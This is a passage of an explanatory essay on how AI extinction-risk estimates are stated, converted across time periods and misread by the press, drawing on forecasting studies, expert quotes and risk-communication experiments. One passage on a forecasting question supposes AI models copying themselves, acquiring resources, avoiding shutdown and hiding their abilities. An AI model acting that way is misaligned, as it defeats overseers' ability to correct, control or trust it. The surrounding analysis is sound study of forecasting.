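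That is the median year *if AGI arrives before 2100*, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. On the same assumption, the institute also gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which convert to 20% and 60%.

| AGI arrives by the end of | Assuming arrival before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
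| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Without the assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2058 if it rises evenly over that interval. As with the tournament, the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, so it's possible that no single expert gave both.

The last column also gives the chance of arrival per year. It averages about 1.6% through 2039, rises to about 2.6% from 2040 to 2050, stays close to that until 2065 and then falls to about 2%. If AGI had not arrived by the start of 2040, someone who held these views would lower their probability of its arrival before 2100 from 80% to 75%. Their median year, assuming arrival before 2100, would move from 2050 to about 2058.

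Strictly, the experts were predicting whether and when a majority of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. They might agree only some time after a system meets the definition, or never. The institute had already corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its post launching the panel, because of an error involving a question that asked people to predict other panellists' views.

Some evidence also suggests that the panel underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median expert forecast that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for one model. This is a reason not to treat 2050 as a settled date for AGI, though a result on one benchmark doesn't show that the date is too late.

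Asking for conditional probabilities can also show what a forecast depends on. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070 and then give the chance of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with their median of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without that assumption. Someone who held both views could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5% (0.225/1), because with a higher probability, the risk from that scenario alone would exceed 0.225%. The corresponding limit for the experts, whose medians were 6% and 2%, is 33%. These limits are approximate because the two questions defined extinction slightly differently.

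Hadshar also gives the answers for 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' median rises from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rises from 6% to 7%. As in the 2023 study, the group that is less worried about this century assigns more risk to the next one.

### Asking the same people twice

None of the calculations so far involves a change of mind, which researchers can observe only by asking the same person about the same claim twice. A survey that recruits new respondents each time can show a shift in opinion among AI researchers, but the shift may come from a change in who answered. The forecasting company FutureSearch points out that when famous people in AI make specific predictions at all, they generally don't update them. Their changes of view therefore go unrecorded.

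At the start and end of the study of concerned and sceptical forecasters, the same 22 people estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The eight weeks between the estimates are far too small a share of the 77-year forecast period to explain a fall of five points. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The tournament also lasted long enough for people to reconsider, but *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the results, reports that few of them changed their minds.

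The LEAP panel, which is designed to last three years, has produced a larger set of repeated answers. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because 2040 is a fixed date, this is a real revision, and the averaging rule applies.

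The rise doesn't show that the panellists broke the rule. They all saw the same nine months of progress, which may have been faster than most had expected. In addition, the scale measures how much AI changes society, for better or worse, so a higher score is not a higher estimate of the risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues came closer to the subject of this dispute by asking people in advance how their credence in a catastrophe would change. One question was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A concerned participant, whom the study calls Riley, thought this 55% likely. It would raise Riley's credence in an existential catastrophe by 2100 from 30% to 35%. If it didn't happen, the credence would fall to 23.9%, and

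0.55 × 35% + 0.45 × 23.9% = 30%.

Riley will therefore probably become more worried by 2031, and knows it, without expecting to be more worried on average.

Another concerned participant, Ume, would react in the opposite way, dropping from 60% to 3% if the organisation reached that conclusion, because a dangerous system clever enough to escape would probably hide its abilities. Ume gave this outcome only a 6% chance. In the other 94% of cases, Ume's credence would have to rise to 63.6% to keep the average at 60%. So Ume, too, will probably become slightly more worried, but because the organisation has not reached that conclusion.

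The researchers asked each participant for only three of the four numbers and calculated the last, so the average always comes out right. The answers could still be incoherent if the fourth number came out below zero. This happens when someone gives a 1% chance of catastrophe overall but a 10% chance of an event that would raise it to 50%, since that event alone would contribute 5 percentage points. The researchers asked people who gave such answers to revise them, and only six of the 647 sets of answers remained incoherent. This shows that the forecasters could, with some help, describe a coherent plan for changing their minds, but not that they will follow it. Asking Riley and Ume again after 2030, when most of the questions will have answers, could test whether they do.

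## How stated estimates are misread

Riley and Ume answered questions that specified the event and the end date. People who talk to journalists about AI risk usually give a number in a sentence or two. The interviewer may supply the time period, or nobody may state one. The next journalist then compares the number with one the same person gave years earlier.

### Geoffrey Hinton's 10%

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has given some of the most quoted figures. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. The Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* compared this with his earlier figure of 10% for "a catastrophic outcome for humanity" and presented the change as a rise. Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has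 become more likely* (2024) did the same. Julia Conley, writing for Common Dreams, went further and reported that Hinton had previously put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10%. But the earlier figure, as the Irish Examiner worded it, had no time frame and was not specifically about extinction.

Hinton's own account was ambiguous. In the exchange reproduced in the blog post *AI vs hoomans🍌* (2024), he was asked whether he had changed his analysis and said, "Not really, 10% to 20%." When the programme's guest editor, the former chancellor Sajid Javid, told him he was going up, Hinton replied, "If anything."

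The two figures don't show whether Hinton had raised his estimate, because the time limit on the earlier one is missing. If the earlier 10% was for the next 20 years, the same annual risk adds up to 14.6% over 30 years, which is in the middle of the new range, so he need not have changed his mind. But suppose the 10% had no time limit. Extinction within 30 years would be a catastrophe, so if he gave it 15%, he must have given at least 15% to a catastrophe at any time, up from 10%. He also said that AI was developing "much faster" than he had expected, which would be a good reason to raise a 30-year figure. He had probably become a little more worried, but the evidence for that is his comment about the pace of AI.

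His later figures seem to fall and then rise again. In September 2026 the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked him whether the risk of AI wiping out humanity, perhaps within a decade, was above 10%. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he replied that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%. He added that nobody knew how to give a sensible estimate. In October, DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* reported that he had told the Guardian the risk was 10% to 20% over the coming decades. The article contrasted this with the 10% he gave in 2023.

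A person who sees a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and a 15% chance by 2055 could give both of Hinton's 2026 answers without changing their mind. But someone who noticed only the percentages would think that Hinton had become less worried by September and more worried again within weeks.

Hinton's estimate of the near-term danger may even have risen between December 2024 and September 2026, despite the apparent fall. A steady risk that adds up to 10–20% over thirty years is between 3.5% and 7.2% over ten, so 10% within ten years would be a higher estimate unless he had always expected most of the danger to come early. He also may not have meant a decade, since the period came from Derbyshire's question. When she repeated his answer, she left the period out, and he said "Yes" to that version.

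He did describe one change of mind in that interview. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), reports that he used to estimate 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. The passage of time explains only part of this, because if he said 10 to 20 years in 2023, that estimate would have become 7 to 17 years by 2026.

It is less clear what he expects to happen in those ten years. 凤凰网 takes him to mean a catastrophe. The Israeli site סרוגים, in *"אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר*, takes his shortened timetable to be about when AI will become smarter than people. If the second reading is right, he should now think a catastrophe before 2037 is more likely, but he need not think one is more likely to happen eventually.

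### Two meanings of "decade"

Derbyshire was asking about the views of people at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, had resigned the day before with a public warning. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) describes this as a warning about the next ten years. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) uses "within a decade" in the question to Hinton and "by the end of the decade" in the account of Coxon's warning.

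In September 2026, the end of the decade was a little over four years away, counting 2030 as its last year. A 10% risk over that period averages 2.4% a year, while a 10% risk over the ten years to September 2036 averages 1.05% a year.

The 10% may not be Coxon's figure. 凤凰网 attributes the estimate of more than 10% within ten years to him, but סרוגים attributes it to Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who publicly agreed with him. Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade uses "could" and gives no probability. A reader who combines Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's percentage gets an annual risk more than twice as high as Hubinger's figure implies.

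### Different periods, events and conditions

Two people's figures can also be hard to compare because they may refer to different events. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) discusses estimates of about 10–25% from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and says Toby Ord put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at one in six, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes Ord's estimates as covering the next 100 years, as his book *The Precipice* (2020) does. The book gives a one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe, which need not mean extinction, from "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours.

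Changing Ord's period to "by 2100" makes little difference. At a constant annual risk, 10% over 100 years is equivalent to 8.1% over the 80 years to the end of 2100. The missing period in the other estimates matters far more.

Amodei's figure is an example. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an interview in which he put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. His estimate combined the danger from the AI itself with the danger from people, organisations and countries, and he gave no date. A press article, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), lists his P(doom) as 25%, next to 10% for Sundar Pichai of Google and 20% for Elon Musk, and gives no period for any of them.

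In 2023, the AI researcher Paul Christiano did estimate what might happen within a set period, but that period is the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes his estimates, and the table lists them beside the others.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years |
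| Amodei | 10–25% | Civilisation-scale catastrophe, including through human actions | None |
| Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI | Next 30 years |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | 10 years after powerful AI |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 10 years after powerful AI |

These figures don't show whether Amodei is more worried than Ord. Ord's 10% over a century averages 0.105% a year. If Amodei's upper figure of 25% also covers a century, it averages 0.29% a year, nearly three times as much. If it covers the next ten years, it averages 2.8% a year, 27 times as much.

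Ord and Amodei also divide up the causes differently. Ord has a separate estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, Amodei's figure would cover the result, while Ord could count it under pandemics. Combining this with his AI estimate gives about 13%, so this difference could explain a few percentage points of any gap between him and Amodei.

Comparing Christiano's 20% with a figure for a calendar date requires a view about when powerful AI will arrive. If someone accepts the 20% and thinks there is a 50% chance that such AI will exist by the end of 2040, this implies a 10% chance that it arrives by then and most humans die within the following ten years. Their estimate for the end of 2050 would be somewhat higher, because the AI might also arrive in the 2040s, but it could easily be lower than "20% by 2050". The choice of event also matters a great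 deal, since Christiano's two figures share a period and a condition but differ by more than a factor of two.

Readers can mistake a conditional claim for certainty about the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named conservation of expected evidence, wrote a book with Nate Soares called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As International Business Times explains, the claim is about what happens if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods. Someone could be 95% sure that everyone would die in that case, but think there is only a 60% chance that anyone will build such AI before 2051. They would then put the risk of everyone dying from it before then at no more than 57%, and their main hope would be that governments stop anyone from building it.

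*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compares estimates from the two ends of the range, computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% and AI researcher Yann LeCun's effectively zero. It gives no time period for either. The two clearly disagree, since someone who thinks the risk is effectively zero does not expect it to add up to 99% over any period. But readers can infer little about the risk over the next few decades from a 99% estimate with no time period. For example, an annual risk of 0.05% adds up to less than 5% in a century and reaches 99% in about 9,200 years.

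### An acceptable risk per year

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, compares estimates like these with the risk people would accept. In the press article that listed the company heads' figures, he takes one in ten million per year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He argues that extinction would be much worse, so the acceptable chance of it must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

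He made a similar comparison on 2 December 2025, in testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he put the acceptable risk at about 1 in 100 million per year and said he had heard nothing from company heads and other experts to suggest that the real risk was anywhere close to that.

A reader who divides 10% by one in 100 million gets ten million, but this compares the risk over many years with the tolerable risk for one year. Russell's own multiples are a hundred times smaller. They fit a 10% risk over a century, or roughly 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion. He may well have converted the risk to an annual figure himself.

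The undated estimates could refer to other periods, and the multiple depends on which one we assume.

| Probability | Assumed period | Risk per year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 years | 0.105% | 105,000 |
| 10% | 30 years | 0.35% | 350,000 |
| 25% | 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 |
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million |

Russell's conclusion holds in every row, and it would hold for much lower estimates too. His looser limit allows a risk of at most one in a million over a century. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction by AI before the end of 2100, and even that, averaged over the period, is about 4,900 times the limit. Their median for the years to 2030 alone averages about 12 times the limit. Someone who thinks current systems are nearly harmless could therefore reject Russell's "100,000 times" as a description of today's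 AI and still conclude that its risk exceeds his limit.

Allowing for the difference in events doesn't bring the developers' estimates within Russell's limit either. His limit is for extinction, and Amodei's 10–25% is for something broader. If only one in a hundred of the catastrophes Amodei has in mind would end in extinction, his 10% would imply a 0.1% chance of extinction. Spread over a century, that is still about 1,000 times the limit.

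A 10% risk from AI would have to be spread over about 10.5 million years to average one in 100 million a year. It therefore exceeds that limit over any realistic period, even though a yearly limit is an awkward standard for a danger that people face only once. A nuclear reactor can melt down in any year that it runs, but if the danger from AI comes mainly from a single transition to superintelligence, there is no natural number of years to divide it by.

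A critic would do better to reject the limit itself. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery suggests that people might accept a large risk in return for much longer lives, and Russell's limit doesn't allow that exchange. The other option is to reject the estimates. Russell testified that he didn't know where the widely quoted numbers came from, and described one of them, a 25% he attributed to the economist Daron Acemoglu, as a best guess. But his argument doesn't need the estimates if developers have to show that their systems are safe enough, because they can't show that the risk is below one in 100 million without a reliable estimate.

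### "Closer to danger"

Official statements and company documents often describe a growing danger without giving a probability. Amodei, for example, wrote in a 2026 essay that the world was much closer to real danger than it had been in 2023. A reader who remembers his estimate of 10–25% may take this to mean that he has raised it.

Suppose that in 2023 a woman gave a 15% chance to an AI catastrophe between 2028 and 2032, and saw no danger in any other year. If she had learned nothing new by 2026, she would still say 15%, but she could truthfully add that the world was closer to danger, because the dangerous years were now two years away instead of five. To show that Amodei had raised his estimate, a critic would need figures he gave in both 2023 and 2026 for the same claim, such as "an AI catastrophe happens before 2051".

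Testimony to legislators can be misread in the same way. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models which people could use against us, or which could escape human control, were "on the horizon". He was describing how soon such models might exist. International Business Times also quotes a TED talk in which he said that people had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that it might be only a few years away. That is a change of mind about when AI will arrive. It gives him a reason to raise an estimate of the risk over the next ten years, but not necessarily an estimate with no time limit.

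### One trip or a lifetime of driving

Even a listener who fully understands an estimate may react differently depending on the period it covers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number rested on neither science nor research. In his October 2026 interview, Hinton replied, according to DoNews, that he was not making a prediction and only wanted to convey that the danger was real and serious. He said that if someone told you a car had a 10% chance of overturning, you wouldn't get in.

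The comparison is persuasive partly because a car journey is short. Hinton's 10–20% covers several decades, a period over which people accept quite large risks from cars. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) estimated that an American car trip had a 1 in 3.5 million chance of ending in a fatal accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, those chances rise to roughly 1% and 33%.

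Slovic and his co-authors suspected that people didn't wear seat belts because they thought about one trip at a time. They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper and randomly divided them into two groups. One group saw the probabilities for a single trip, and the other saw them for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 10% expected to change how often they wore a belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

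People who saw the single-trip figures also read that the risk was too small to make belts worthwhile, while the others read that it was high enough to make belts important. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the numbers from that of the advice. It also measured only what people said they would do.

In a larger follow-up that looked at behaviour, *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) randomly assigned 285 people to eight groups. Five groups received radio or television messages about the lifetime risk, including the warning that one driver in three would suffer a serious injury. The others saw a seat-belt film that didn't mention this risk, a drunk-driving film, or no message. In the lifetime-risk groups, between 11% and 31% of people later reported wearing belts more often, compared with 6% of those who received no message.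 But so did 14% of those who saw the drunk-driving film, which didn't mention belts. The researchers also observed a sharp rise in actual belt use during the study, but could not attribute it to any particular message.

Research on floods has found a similar effect on how dangerous a risk seems. In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) report two studies in which people perceived more danger when given information about a longer period, such as 30 years, than about one year. In the second study, people's own experience of flooding also influenced how they interpreted the information. In a third, people who had looked at photographs of flooded houses perceived more risk than a control group. The researchers concluded that fear affects how people judge a risk. If so, a frightening description of an AI catastrophe could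 also make a given percentage seem larger.

Later experiments tested whether the period over which a risk is stated changes what people do when money is at stake. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) asked people to decide in each round whether to insure an imaginary house. Insurance cost 450 units of play money, and a flood would cost an uninsured owner 45,000. About one participant in a hundred, chosen at random, received real money based on their decisions. Some participants learned that there was a 1% chance of a flood each year, and others that there was a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years, which is the same risk.

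In the main flood experiment, with 2,076 people, about 62% of those who saw the annual figure bought insurance in the first round. The share was 15 percentage points higher among those who saw the 30-year figure, and most of the difference lasted through 15 rounds. Among people who really lived in flood-prone areas, the difference was only about 6 points. The insurance cost exactly the expected loss, 1% of 45,000, so neither buying it nor declining it was a mistake.

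Making the period even longer had no further effect. Figures for 5, 10, 30 and 200 years all raised purchases by 14 to 17 points over the annual figure, even though the stated probability rose from about 5% to 87%. To find out why, Chaudhry and colleagues gave 2,303 people probabilities for either 10 or 200 years. A given probability implies about one-twentieth of the annual risk when it covers 200 years instead of 10. Yet purchases were only about 10 percentage points lower on average for the 200-year period. People took the period into account, but if they were deciding about one year's insurance, they adjusted for it far too little.

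A climate forecast can give a definite outcome and an uncertain date, such as a rise of at least 2°C sometime between 2054 and 2083, or it can give a range of outcomes for a fixed date. *Does when really feel more certain than if* describes two new studies that found no difference in how much the two kinds of forecast worry people, although some researchers had reported that the first kind worries people more. The new studies don't contradict the flood experiments, which compared a short period with a long one. But they mean we shouldn't assume Hinton's "ten years or less" alarms people more than a percentage for a fixed date would.

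Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction over 30 years could honestly call the risk 0.35% a year, but should expect some listeners to find that less worrying. Giving both figures is a reasonable compromise. When Chaudhry and colleagues showed people in flood-prone areas the annual and 30-year figures together, the level of purchases was between the levels for each figure alone.

### What an estimate must state

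*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. Speakers can't do much about the lack of a method, but they can make clear what they are estimating. A usable estimate states:

- the event, precisely enough that people could agree on whether it had happened;
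- the start and end dates of the period;
- any conditions, such as "if someone builds superhuman AI" or "if governments do nothing more";
- the date on which the person made the estimate.

The date of an estimate is easy to forget, but without it readers can't tell which years "within a decade" covers or what the speaker knew at the time.

Hinton's answer in September 2026 could be rewritten in full as: "On 9 September 2026, I put the chance that AI kills all humans between today and the end of 2036 at 10%, allowing for whatever governments and companies are likely to do about it." Most of these details are in the interview, but Hinton would have to confirm the period, which he took from the question, and the final clause, since he didn't say whether his figure assumed any new safety measures. He might also want to replace "10%" with a range, given his doubts about whether anyone can estimate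 the risk.

The rewritten version would also reveal a change of mind that the original could hide. Suppose an interviewer asks Hinton about the next ten years again in September 2030, and he again says 10%. His view would appear unchanged. But if he thought the risk was the same every year and had learned nothing new, his figure for the end of 2036 should have fallen to about 6% by then, because fewer years would remain. If he still gave 10% for that date, he would have become more worried.
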